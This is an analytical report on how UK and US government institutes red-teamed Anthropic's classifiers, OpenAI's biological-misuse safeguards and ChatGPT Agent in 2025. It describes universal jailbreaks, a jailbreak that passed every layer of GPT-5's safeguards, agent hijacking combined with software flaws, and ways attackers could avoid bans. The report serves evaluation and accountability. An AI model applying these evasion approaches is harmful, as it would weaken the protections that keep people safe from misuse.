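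Anthropic relied partly on automated tests of the version it was about to release. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of attacks that outsiders had used successfully against an early system, while the previous version blocked 93.1%. These are strong results against attacks Anthropic already knew about, but they are little evidence of how well the classifiers would block new ones, which the government testers were looking for.

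The May report also states that bounty hunters and other red-teamers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that Anthropic had "effective remediations available for all of these". An available remedy may not be in use, and the company gives no results for individual repairs. It does give evidence from a test that quick repairs can work. Its researchers took old attacks, generated variations on the first half and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though deploying one could take days. Anthropic expected that some attacks would get around this method and require new defences, which could take weeks or months. The universal jailbreak that led to the redesign seems to have been one of these attacks.

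One experiment in the report tested whether a jailbreak was useful in practice. Anthropic asked 24 people with a scientific or technical education but no biology experience to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight used only the internet, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a guarded model and a jailbreak that an expert had developed. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the internet group, while the helpful-only group did significantly better than both. The groups were small, and Anthropic cautions that the result may not hold for other jailbreaks. It has published no similar comparison for the jailbreaks that the government testers found.

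These results do not name any government testers. Anthropic mentions "external partners" who tested release candidates, and the institutes may have been among them.

### What is missing from the September post

The table lists the institutes' tests alongside the others. In the bounties, an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards.

| Test | Recorded effort | Attacks that answered every question |
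|---|---|---|
| First bounty, prototype classifiers | More than 3,000 hours | None |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours by the 339 | Four, one of them judged universal |
| Bounty, older pair of classifiers | 695,000 queries | Four, after 27 hours on average |
| Bounty, exchange classifier | 226,000 queries | One, after 100 hours |
| Bounty, intermediate version | 569,000 queries | None, but outside experts found some |
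| Bounty, final version | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | None |
| Institutes' tests | Not published | Several universal jailbreaks, number not published |

Anthropic presents its five kinds of finding "as examples" and does not say how many weaknesses the testers found in total. It also gives no hours or success rates, so a reader cannot tell how long the universal jailbreaks took or how often they worked. Anthropic measured such things for the other tests, but it may have had good reasons not to publish them here. The testers had privileged access, so their hours would be a poor guide to how long an outsider would need, and exact success rates might help an attacker choose a method.

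Other omissions are harder to explain on security grounds. Anthropic doesn't say which institute found what, or which model or version of the classifiers had each weakness. It says only that the testers worked on "models like Claude Opus 4 and 4.1". It also gives no dates, so outsiders can't work out how long a weakness remained open in a public product.

The post also does not mention retests. The institutes continued to receive Anthropic's latest systems, so they may well have attacked the repaired versions, but no results are public. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it generally runs a dedicated bounty on the new version before deploying a significant change to the classifiers. The bounty tests the new system as a whole but does not show that a particular attack found by a government institute no longer works. Anthropic also concedes in the report that jailbreaks from the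 bounty and from external red-teaming had taken longer to fix than it had hoped, and that it was still working on the most recent. Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025.

### The system cards

Anthropic's system cards add little about the institutes' safeguard tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports joint testing by the two institutes before release, covering potential catastrophic risks from weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously. It gives no results from attacks on the classifiers. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic writes that its work with government partners "will help validate" its security measures, which suggests the validation was still to come.

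Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 seems to conflict with the September post. It states that the company "did not conduct new pre-deployment evaluations with external government partners" for that release because the model was only a modest improvement. Five weeks later, Anthropic wrote that each institute had evaluated classifiers on models like Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. Both statements can be true if the addendum refers only to tests of what the model can do, which is the most likely reading because it goes on to discuss the model's capability threshold. The post's phrase "prior to deployment" could also refer to new versions of the classifiers rather than to the model. Anthropic has not explained the difference, so the post is weak evidence that either institute tested the safeguards of Opus 4.1 before its release.

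In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic listed red-teaming with US CAISI under the heading of ASL-4, its next, stricter level of protection. The exercise appears to have tested whether the model was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, rather than how well the existing classifiers withstood attack.

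## UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards

From May to August 2025, UK AISI attacked successive versions of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI fixed them as attacks succeeded. OpenAI described the work in the ChatGPT Agent system card of 17 July, the GPT-5 system card of 7 August and its September post. The accounts are mostly compatible, but each omits something that another includes. The most serious omission is in the September post, which does not mention a jailbreak that got past every layer of protection. OpenAI had disclosed that jailbreak in August, while still working on a fix.

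### Access and method

UK AISI's team included experts in attacking AI systems and experts in biosecurity. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal policy on biological misuse. The team could also read the monitor's chain of thought, the reasoning this model writes before it classifies a message. This reasoning is more informative than the classifier scores Anthropic's testers saw because it shows why a message got through, so a tester can target that mistake in the next attempt.

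OpenAI switched off certain protections during the tests so that UK AISI could examine others on their own. For example, it is easier to test whether the monitor catches a dangerous answer when the model does not refuse to write one. OpenAI also disabled the system that bans accounts, so the team could continue after attempts that might have gotten an ordinary user banned. As results came in, OpenAI built custom configurations for further tests. It argues that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for a malicious user to reach without the team's access and skill. This is plausible, but OpenAI does not estimate how much harder.

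OpenAI also supplied the questions, at least at first. In the July card, OpenAI wrote that the government testers used "specific queries provided by OpenAI", and in September it defined biological misuse by its own policies. A fixed set of queries lets both sides judge by the same standard in each round whether an attack is universal. But it also means that UK AISI was testing how well the safeguards enforced OpenAI's policy, not whether the policy forbids the right things. OpenAI lists the policy's boundaries among its remaining risks, since experts disagree about what to restrict in research with both peaceful and harmful uses. UK AISI may have added its own questions later, but OpenAI does not mention any.

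### Seven universal attacks by July

UK AISI first attacked o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released in April, which was protected by an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds of attack and repair, the testers found seven universal attacks, all of which also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. UK AISI probably found them, though OpenAI is slightly unclear about this. It names both institutes before saying that "they" found the attacks, but then praises only UK AISI's investigations.

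All seven attacks also worked on a second product, which suggests that they did not depend on something specific to o3. They may have exploited the monitors used with both models, or behaviors that OpenAI's models share. Because the attacks transferred, the early tests were useful for protecting a product still in development. An attacker can likewise develop an attack on one OpenAI model and use it on another.

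OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven. Because the work was done in rounds, UK AISI probably tested some of the repairs, at least indirectly. But OpenAI also said it would share the updated system with the institute for further testing, so UK AISI had apparently not yet attacked the fully repaired system when OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent.

### The jailbreak that passed every layer

Three weeks later, OpenAI reported on UK AISI's tests of GPT-5. The institute had found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's trained refusals without making its answers worse. In most cases, the monitor then flagged the dangerous content. However, one jailbreak "evades all layers of mitigations and is being patched". OpenAI does not call this jailbreak universal, although the team was looking for universal jailbreaks.

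OpenAI deserves some credit for this sentence, which told the public on release day that a government team had beaten the whole system. But the disclosure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the card. OpenAI argued that its safeguards were sufficient and acknowledged a risk that someone would discover "previously unknown universal jailbreaks" after release, which is a different problem from a jailbreak it already knew about. The list of remaining risks covers unclear policy boundaries, the gradual leaking of information, customers with special access and developers' use of the model, but not the known jailbreak.

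The jailbreak may also have affected ChatGPT Agent, which had been in use since July, but OpenAI did not address this possibility. OpenAI protected GPT-5 with the same monitoring models as the agent, so it ran no new tests of them and reprinted July's results in the August card. An attack that evaded the monitoring on GPT-5 could well have evaded it on the agent too, though the attacker would also have had to overcome the agent's own refusals.

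No later account reports whether the jailbreak was patched, and the September post does not mention the jailbreak. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) refer readers to the GPT-5 card for a description of the biological safeguards. When OpenAI amended the GPT-5 card in April 2026 to add a section on the model's reasoning, it left the words "is being patched" in place.

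In its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a new round of biological misuse tests by expert red-teamers. The testers could still get past the model's own refusals, but the safeguards in the final launch version blocked every serious jailbreak they had found and OpenAI had verified. OpenAI did not name the testers in that passage or say whether they had tried the jailbreak from the previous August.

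OpenAI most likely fixed the jailbreak. Its published procedure is to reproduce a jailbreak, confirm that the safeguards missed it, patch them and update its tests. The two teams were also meeting about once a week. Companies have little reason to revise a sentence in an old system card, so the unchanged wording is weak evidence that the problem persisted. But neither OpenAI nor UK AISI has published the date of a fix or the result of a retest. Retests do not always happen. In 2026, for example, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for hacking requests in GPT-5.5 and, according to The Decoder, could not verify how well the final version of OpenAI's safeguards worked.

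### Results from other testers

OpenAI also hired outside testers. The two system cards contain their results, and the table gives the main figures. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that also tested Anthropic's classifiers, attacked both products. Gray Swan runs an online platform where people try to break AI models.

| Testers | Product | Recorded effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety | ChatGPT Agent, before release | Hours not published | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk threshold |
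| FAR.AI | ChatGPT Agent | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| 19 red-teamers with doctorates in biology | GPT-5, through the developer interface | About 380 hours over 10 days | 46 reported jailbreaks, three with practically useful detail |
| FAR.AI | GPT-5, through the developer interface | 80 hours over one week | Several partial vulnerabilities; one possible way past the monitor, with much worse answers |
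| Gray Swan's participants | GPT-5 | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful reports, of six distinct kinds |
| UK AISI | o3, then both products | May to August, hours not published | Seven universal attacks by July; several jailbreaks of GPT-5, one past every layer |

Of the 179 submissions, the testers considered 110 unsafe and sent the rest for review, including 25 complaints that the agent had refused harmless questions. OpenAI patched some of the 16 above the threshold and decided that others were permitted content, but did not say how many fell into each group. The 19 biologists produced a report about every eight hours. Most of their reports contained some forbidden material, but only three contained specific instructions that OpenAI thought would help someone make a weapon.

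According to OpenAI, its monitor would have blocked all three of the biologists' useful answers. OpenAI also checked 60 of the Gray Swan examples, ten of each kind. The monitor would have blocked 58, and the other two were grading errors. So the model's refusals failed fairly often under expert attack, and OpenAI relied on a single later layer, the monitor, which would have caught nearly all the answers it checked. FAR.AI had already called the monitoring a potential single point of failure in July, according to OpenAI's summary, though it also found ChatGPT Agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

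UK AISI's August jailbreak is the most informative result in the GPT-5 card because it is the only one in which OpenAI acknowledges that a tester got past both the refusals and the monitor without a reported loss of quality. UK AISI had months and could read the monitor's reasoning, while FAR.AI had 80 hours and access through the developer interface. Any of these differences could explain why UK AISI found a complete jailbreak and FAR.AI did not, so the comparison does not show that UK AISI's team was more skilled than the others.

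OpenAI also tested what people without biological training could learn from ChatGPT Agent before its release. Contractors with backgrounds in other sciences and engineering answered long questions about making two dangerous agents, once with ordinary internet resources and once with ChatGPT Agent available. The average score rose from 44.7% without ChatGPT Agent to 50.5% with it on one quiz, and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. The study was designed to detect only a large benefit, and it found none. This is fair evidence that an ordinary novice gained little from ChatGPT Agent with its safeguards in place. OpenAI does not report giving the participants a working jailbreak, as Anthropic did in its similar experiment, so the scores do not show what a novice could have done with one of UK AISI's attacks.

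### What changed in the September account

| Point | July card | August card | September post |
|---|---|---|---|
| System tested | o3 with earlier safeguards; attacks also worked on early ChatGPT Agent | GPT-5 and prototype safeguards | Safeguards of both products |
| Questions used | Supplied by OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated; OpenAI's policies define misuse |
| Findings | Seven universal attacks in four rounds | Several jailbreaks of the model, one past every layer | More than a dozen vulnerability reports, including universal jailbreaks of the monitors and configuration flaws |
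| Repairs | All seven attacks patched | One patch in progress | Kinds of repair, without a count |
| Retests | Planned for the updated system | Not stated | Repeated during the work; no result for the released system |
| Account bans | Not stated for UK AISI's tests | Not stated for UK AISI's tests | Disabled during testing |
| UK AISI's view of the safeguards | None | None | "substantially strengthened" |

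The September post contains much more about repairs. OpenAI says that some of UK AISI's reports led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in how the safeguards enforce its policy, and some to further training of the classifiers. It also used a set of universal jailbreaks, which UK AISI had found by hand and with automated tools, both to improve the monitors and to measure their performance. As with Anthropic's tests on known jailbreaks, success on that set is little evidence of how the monitors handle new attacks. OpenAI did not publish the measurements, and when the post appeared, its latest public test results for the monitor were from July.

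The configuration flaws are new in the September post and may be its most useful addition. UK AISI found gaps through which harmful material could enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. Even a better-trained monitor cannot catch material that never reaches it. Testers can find such gaps only by attacking the complete product, and OpenAI says this part of the work was especially valuable. In the July card, OpenAI had stated that its protections covered all of ChatGPT Agent's traffic, and the flaws show how such a claim can fail in practice. OpenAI says it fixed them through various changes to the product's configuration, but it does not say whether the flaws existed only in prototypes or also in a product that people were using.

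The counts are hard to reconcile. Seven universal attacks, several jailbreaks of GPT-5 and a few configuration flaws could together make up the "more than a dozen" reports, but reports and attacks might not match one to one. OpenAI says that it "triaged" the reports, meaning that it assessed and prioritized them. Unlike the July card, the September post does not state that OpenAI had patched everything. It also omits that the tests began on an older model with OpenAI's own questions, and that UK AISI had beaten every layer around the time of GPT-5's release.

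In September, OpenAI probably also credited biological testing with hours that people spent on other dangers. It described UK AISI's work as complementing other tests of its biological safeguards, including more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns. The GPT-5 card had given the same figure for the work of more than 400 outside testers on all the subjects OpenAI had them examine, including violent attacks and prompt injection. The card gives hours for only two of the biological exercises, about 460 in total, though the others certainly took time as well.

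### The view attributed to UK AISI

According to OpenAI, UK AISI thinks that "the safeguards of the full moderation system" became substantially stronger during the collaboration. This describes only the improvement, not the level of protection reached, so it could be true of safeguards that were weak in May and only moderately strong in August. The starting point was also an older model with older safeguards. On the same difficult prompts, o3 gave a safe answer 82.9% of the time and GPT-5 92.1%. If the "full moderation system" includes the model's own refusals, some of the improvement came from replacing the model rather than from fixing what UK AISI had found.

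OpenAI then says that, towards the end of the work, finding universal attacks that evaded all the moderation took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags. So UK AISI was apparently still finding such attacks after about three months of repairs. The August jailbreak was probably one of them. If so, OpenAI alludes to it in the September post but doesn't disclose that it released GPT-5 before fixing the vulnerability.

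UK AISI has measured this kind of progress by the expert time needed to find jailbreaks. In its later review of trends in AI, it reported that this time had risen 40-fold for biological misuse between two models released six months apart, but that it had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. No similar figure is public for the rounds of repair between May and August 2025, so outsiders cannot tell what "substantially" means.

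In its September post, OpenAI did not indicate whether UK AISI expected to break the system again. OpenAI later reported the institute's opinion more fully in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers tests of safeguards against hacking. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of those tests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and repair them, but reported that UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. These results concern hacking and a much later model, so they are not evidence about the biological safeguards of 2025.

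### Whether an attacker would have been banned

OpenAI's main reassurance about the August jailbreak was that creating it would have set off numerous flags and eventually led to a ban. In September, OpenAI extended this argument to "any malicious actor attempting to develop an exploit", but said only that monitoring would "likely" flag such a person.

UK AISI's tests could support only the first part of this argument, by showing that its attacks set off many flags. Because OpenAI had disabled bans, the tests didn't show whether the flags would have led to a review, how soon a reviewer would have acted, or whether a ban would have come before the attack worked. OpenAI has not published how many flags the attacks set off or how many lead to a ban. The claim that OpenAI would have stopped an attacker is therefore an inference.

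OpenAI separately tested its enforcement process by running two days of traffic from its own red-teamers through it. The process put every red-teamer active on those days in the queue for high-risk human review, and OpenAI's staff reviewed and banned the accounts. The test shows that the process can identify people who attack the system intensively, and that reviewers will ban them. OpenAI does not say how many accounts there were, how long the bans took or whether the reviewers knew about the exercise. Red-teamers also make many harmful requests in a short time, and someone who asked a few questions a week would be harder to pick out among ordinary biology students and researchers.

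The Gray Swan results also support OpenAI's case. Participants made about 100 attempts for each successful report, and OpenAI says its system blocked them every four messages on average. If each attempt took at least one message, a typical success came after about 25 blocks. This estimate is rough, because participants varied in skill and may have learned from one another, but it suggests that an ordinary attacker would give OpenAI plenty of warning, provided the blocks all came from one account.

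A real attacker might set off more or fewer flags than UK AISI did. An outsider who could not read the monitor's reasoning would need more attempts and would set off more flags. But flags had no consequences for UK AISI, so it had no reason to avoid them. An attacker who feared a ban could work slowly, use several accounts or develop part of the attack on a different model. The seven attacks that worked on both o3 and ChatGPT Agent suggest that the last of these is possible. OpenAI has measures against people who return under new accounts, but it has not published any test of them. According to OpenAI, by July 2026 the consequences of a review ranged from additional monitoring to a ban in the more serious cases.

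The argument is weakest when the attacker uses a jailbreak that someone else developed. Most of the flags come from failed attempts, and a working jailbreak that evades every layer may set off very few. Once the developer has posted it online, banning the developer's account is too late to stop others from using it. To deal with this, OpenAI watches social media for published jailbreaks, pays selected researchers to report new ones and searches its own traffic for signs of them. How well these measures work depends on how quickly OpenAI finds and repairs a jailbreak, and it has not published that time for the one UK AISI found in August.

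## CAISI's security test of ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, US CAISI tested whether an outsider could take control of ChatGPT Agent while someone else was using it. It found two vulnerabilities and built an attack that worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have acted as the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. These facts come from OpenAI's September post, the only detailed public account of the test.

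### What an attacker could reach

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), ChatGPT Agent browsed the web and ran code on its own virtual computer, and could also read information from apps the user had connected, such as Gmail. A user could ask it to plan a dinner and buy the ingredients, and it would visit the shops' websites and fill in the forms.

Many such tasks need an account. When the agent reached a login page, it paused and asked the user to take over the browser and sign in, a step OpenAI designed so that ChatGPT never saw the password. After a login, however, a website usually leaves a cookie in the browser, a small file that lets it recognise the user on later visits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the product's help page, says these cookies persisted between sessions. An intruder who controlled the agent's computer would therefore not need the password, because the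 websites would already treat that browser as the user's.

The potential harm depended on which accounts the user had signed in to. A shopping account might expose an address and order history. An email account is worse because other services send their password-reset codes there. The help page gives the example of a malicious web comment containing instructions for the agent to fetch such a code and pass it on.

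OpenAI knew that the agent's ability to act made successful attacks more harmful, and it had measured how well the model resisted planted instructions. The OpenAI system card reports that in tests with the visual browser, the model ignored irrelevant instructions 95% of the time. It resisted 78% of attempts to extract data already in the conversation and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. Operator, an earlier browsing product, had scored 80% and 75% on the last two tests when it ran on o3. These figures cover the model alone, without the filters and approval requests around it. Because the model alone failed to resist many of these attempts, the agent's security depended heavily on the rest of the product, which US CAISI went on to attack.

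### From two flaws to a working attack

US CAISI had access to the agent before its release and used that access to learn how the system was built. Its team, which had expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agents, then attacked the released product and found two conventional vulnerabilities, of a kind that also occurs in software without AI. The team at first considered them useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections seemed to make them impossible to exploit.

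The testers later found that they could bypass those protections by combining the software flaws with agent hijacking. OpenAI reports that the complete attack could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other sites where they had logged in. It does not say that the attack reached the user's own device. OpenAI says the attack worked only "under certain circumstances", which it does not describe. The testers also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

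The most useful lesson of the test probably comes from the team's change of mind. A conventional security review might have recorded the two flaws as harmless, and a test of the model's behaviour alone would probably have missed them. The weaknesses in the software and the model became serious only in combination, so a company that tests the two separately may underestimate both.

### A success rate without a number of trials

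OpenAI puts the success rate of the full attack at approximately 50% but does not publish the number of trials. Without it, readers cannot tell how precise the figure is. Suppose the attack had worked in 5 of 10 trials. (The trial numbers here and in the table are invented.) A standard 95% interval runs from the lowest to the highest true success rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. If X is the number of successes in 10 trials, the two limits solve these equations:

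- lower limit: P(X ≥ 5) = 0.025
- upper limit: P(X ≤ 5) = 0.025

The solutions are about 19% and 81%. With 50 successes in 100 trials, the same method gives a range of about 40% to 60%. Both results are "approximately 50%", but the smaller test could not distinguish an attack that usually fails from one that usually works.

An attacker may also be able to try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for values of p at the ends of both intervals.

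| Invented result | 95% interval for one attempt | At least one success in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 successes in 10 trials | 19% to 81% | 46% to 99% |
| 50 successes in 100 trials | 40% to 60% | 78% to 94% |

Even the lowest of these rates would be alarming for an attack that takes over someone's accounts, so the missing number hardly affects whether the flaws were serious. It matters more for comparisons, such as with another product or with the same product after a fix.

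Real attempts may not be independent. US CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog post first published in January 2025, describes five hijacking tasks that succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the institute's staff tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, practically all the attacks would have succeeded at least once. Instead, success rates varied widely between tasks, which the average does not show. OpenAI does not say whether its 50% covers one scenario or several, or whether every trial met the special conditions the attack required.

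In a bounty programme it opened in 2026, OpenAI accepts reports of agent hijacking only if the finder can reproduce the behaviour at least 50% of the time. US CAISI's attack was close to the level of reliability that the company now requires.

Knowing the number of trials would do little to help an attacker, and OpenAI publishes such numbers elsewhere. The ChatGPT Agent system card reports 30 trials in each configuration of one simulated hacking exercise and 16 in another. It also gives 95% intervals for the quiz scores in OpenAI's study of novices in biology.

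### Dates, users and retests

OpenAI's "one business day" measures how quickly it responded to the report. Users were exposed for longer, from when the flaws entered the product until OpenAI fixed them. OpenAI dates the work with US CAISI to July, and it released the agent on 17 July. If the testers reported the attack that month, the flaws were in public use for about two weeks at most. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), show that Enterprise and Edu customers got access only on 8 August, so they would have escaped this exposure. But OpenAI also mentions "ongoing probing" and gives no date for the discovery or the fix, so the testers may have found the flaws later.

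It is also unclear when OpenAI first heard of the two flaws. OpenAI says US CAISI reported "these attacks" immediately, which may mean that the testers waited until they had a working attack. Waiting would be understandable while they believed the flaws were harmless, but it would have left ChatGPT Agent exposed for longer.

OpenAI does not say whether anyone used the flaws against real users, or whether it searched its records for signs of this. Nobody else may have found the flaws, since they were probably open only briefly and an expert team needed some time to see that they were exploitable. Users cannot check this themselves, but if they had known the dates, they could at least have looked through their account activity for that period.

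No retest by US CAISI is public either. The attack seems to have needed both the software flaws and a hijacked agent, so OpenAI could have stopped it by fixing the software. Such fixes are often quick, which makes the one-day claim plausible. Agent hijacking is much harder to eliminate, and a new software flaw could make it dangerous again, so a useful retest would include new attacks as well as the old one. In the experiments in its technical blog post, CAISI used a version of Claude that resisted most known hijacking attacks. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best new attack that American and British testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time.

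Nobody can now run such a retest on the public product because OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's later browsing feature still has access to the same sensitive material and, according to *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, also stores cookies and signed-in sessions.

### What US CAISI has published on agents

US CAISI does not appear to have published a technical account of the test, but it has written about agent security in general. The blog post on hijacking describes the institute's methods and results, and the institute's staff released their improvements to the testing software for anyone to use. They updated the post in December 2025, after the ChatGPT Agent test, but did not mention that product.

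US CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which sought advice from companies and researchers, also did not mention the test. The institute cited the earlier blog post as evidence that its staff had demonstrated the risk of hijacking. The request concentrated on risks that come from the AI model and set aside flaws shared with ordinary software, although the attack on ChatGPT Agent had combined the two. It asked which kinds of disclosure could create new vulnerabilities, so the institute was apparently still considering how much is safe to reveal.

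A detailed description of the ChatGPT Agent attack might have endangered users of other companies' agents, even after OpenAI's fix. US CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Some attacks designed for one model also worked on others, especially attacks that had first succeeded against a more robust model. This risk justifies withholding the method, but not the dates, the number of trials or the result of a retest.

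The same blog post refers to CAISI's evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which CAISI found easier to hijack than leading American ones. So CAISI is willing to publish security findings about a named developer's models, but it left OpenAI to publish the findings on ChatGPT Agent.

### How finders usually disclose software flaws

In ordinary software security, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, allows time for a repair and then usually publishes their own advisory. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. The advisory typically explains what was wrong and when the maker learned of it, so readers can compare it with the maker's account.

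Some finders set a deadline that the maker cannot veto. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC, a long-established American centre that coordinates such reports, normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a repair exists. It includes the maker's statement even where the maker disagrees. Project Zero (2019), Google's team of security researchers, allows 90 days, but if the maker releases a repair sooner, the team publishes its report 30 days after the repair. Since July 2025, it has also named the maker, the product and the date of its report within a week of reporting a flaw (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*).

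OpenAI's post of 12 September was not late by these standards. If US CAISI reported the attack at the end of July, CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure period would have ended in mid-September. Unusually, only OpenAI published an account of the attack.

The disclosure of a flaw in a similar product that month followed the usual practice. On 18 June, the security company Radware (2025) told OpenAI about a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that could let an attacker steal a user's data. Ynetnews' *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click* reports that OpenAI confirmed the fix on 3 September. Radware published its advisory, *ShadowLeak* (2025), on 18 September, six days after OpenAI's post about US CAISI. Both dates are public, so readers can calculate that 77 days passed between the report and the confirmation. For US CAISI's findings, readers have only OpenAI's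 statement that the repair took one business day.

The comparison has limits because makers and finders do not all follow the same rules. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software, usually requires the maker's consent before publication, except in cases such as active attacks or an unresponsive maker. An advisory is also less urgent when the maker can repair a product on its own servers, because users need not install anything. In a policy of 20 November, OpenAI (2025) said it would generally not request an entry for such flaws in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. But in the same policy, OpenAI promises to agree on a disclosure timetable with the finder once a repair is in place, so its published rules allow for an outside finder's account.

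The US government's vulnerability disclosure guidelines do not settle what US CAISI should have done, because they apply to software, hardware and digital services under federal control, and ChatGPT Agent was a private company's product. Schaffer, Mell and colleagues (2023) wrote the guidelines, *Recommendations for Federal Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines*, for NIST, which houses US CAISI.

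## What the findings show about the strength of the safeguards

The 2025 accounts are good evidence that weaknesses existed and fair evidence that the companies fixed many of them. They contain little evidence of how much harder the systems became to break, and almost none that the systems are now strong enough.

### Four claims and the evidence each needs

One working attack is enough to show that a weakness existed, however long it took to find and however much help the testers had. Anthropic and OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent flaws in their own products, so their accounts are good evidence that the weaknesses existed. UK AISI has also confirmed this in general terms. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a late 2025 talk on the work of the institute's red team, Davies said the team had found attacks on systems including ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers, reported them and worked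 with the companies on fixes.

Confirming that a company has fixed a weakness requires a retest. The old attack and close variations on it should fail against the system the public uses.

To show that a system became harder to break, testers with similar skill and access have to develop new attacks on both the old and new versions and record how much effort each attack took. A better score on old attacks is not enough, because the company may have trained its safeguards on them.

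Judging whether a system is strong enough also requires a standard for which attackers the safeguards should stop, how much time and money those attackers are assumed to have, and how often a failure is tolerable. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The AI Security Institute published an example for misuse safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic's safeguards report and OpenAI's system cards contain parts of such an argument.

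| Claim | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's biological safeguards | Security of ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weakness existed | Five kinds described | More than a dozen reports | Two flaws and a working attack |
| The company fixed it | Changes reported for four kinds; work continuing on automated attacks | Seven attacks patched by July; no completed fix reported for the August jailbreak | Fixed within one business day, according to OpenAI |
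| The system became harder to break | Anthropic's judgement, without figures from the institutes | UK AISI's view as OpenAI reports it, without figures | No comparison published |
| The system is strong enough | Argued in May from Anthropic's own threat model | Argued in the system cards; not part of UK AISI's reported view | No standard published |

### The argument from finding and fixing

A reader who concludes from the September posts that the safeguards are adequate probably reasons like this:

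1. Experts attacked the safeguards.
2. They found flaws.
3. The companies fixed the flaws.
4. Later flaws took more effort to find.
5. Therefore, the safeguards are adequate.

Neither company makes the argument this way. In September, both said their safeguards had improved but did not say they were sufficient, though OpenAI's August system card had argued that its safeguards were.

Experts attacked the safeguards, but they examined only part of what the companies need to protect. OpenAI supplied the questions for at least the early British tests, for example. The AI Security Institute also says in its September note that the testing had aims other than measuring strength, namely helping governments understand AI's risks and helping developers make their systems more secure. A team with these aims will look where it expects to find flaws, so the attacks it tries are not a representative sample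 of those a system might face.

The number of flaws the institutes found is hard to interpret. A long list may mean that the safeguards were poor, that the testers were good, or that they had plenty of time. FAR.AI wrote in its third-quarter newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), that it had also found "critical vulnerabilities" in the misuse safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and had worked with both companies to reduce the risks. Some of these may have been flaws the institutes also found. If the companies had published how far the testers' findings overlapped, outsiders could roughly estimate how many flaws remained, because two teams that keep finding the same few flaws have probably found most of the ones they are able to find.

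The companies probably fixed most of the flaws they were told about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, although they think the safeguards as a whole are not robust. But the companies don't report fixing all of the flaws. In September, Anthropic was still working to address the automated attacks, and OpenAI has never reported finishing its patch for the August jailbreak.

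The evidence that attacks came to require more effort is weaker. OpenAI says only that the later universal attacks took sophisticated techniques, and Anthropic makes no similar statement. Anthropic's most recent finding may even suggest the opposite, because the testers had built software that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one, and such software can make later attacks easier.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. A system that once took experts ten minutes to break and now takes them seven hours may still be too easy to break. The argument needs a standard for how hard it should be. Anthropic's May 2025 forecast of how rarely highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available comes close to one, and by February 2026 the company had learned of none since the forecast. This is better evidence of adequacy than any number of repaired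 flaws, because it concerns the attack Anthropic considers most important. But it depends on Anthropic's own searches, which would miss a jailbreak that its finder kept private.

### How hard the next flaw is to find

Repairs make a system's strength harder to judge. Before a repair, the testers know how much effort a successful attack took. Afterwards that attack no longer works, and nobody knows how much effort the next one will take. Readers of OpenAI's July system card, for example, could infer that the seven attacks OpenAI had patched would fail, but not how long an eighth successful attack would take.

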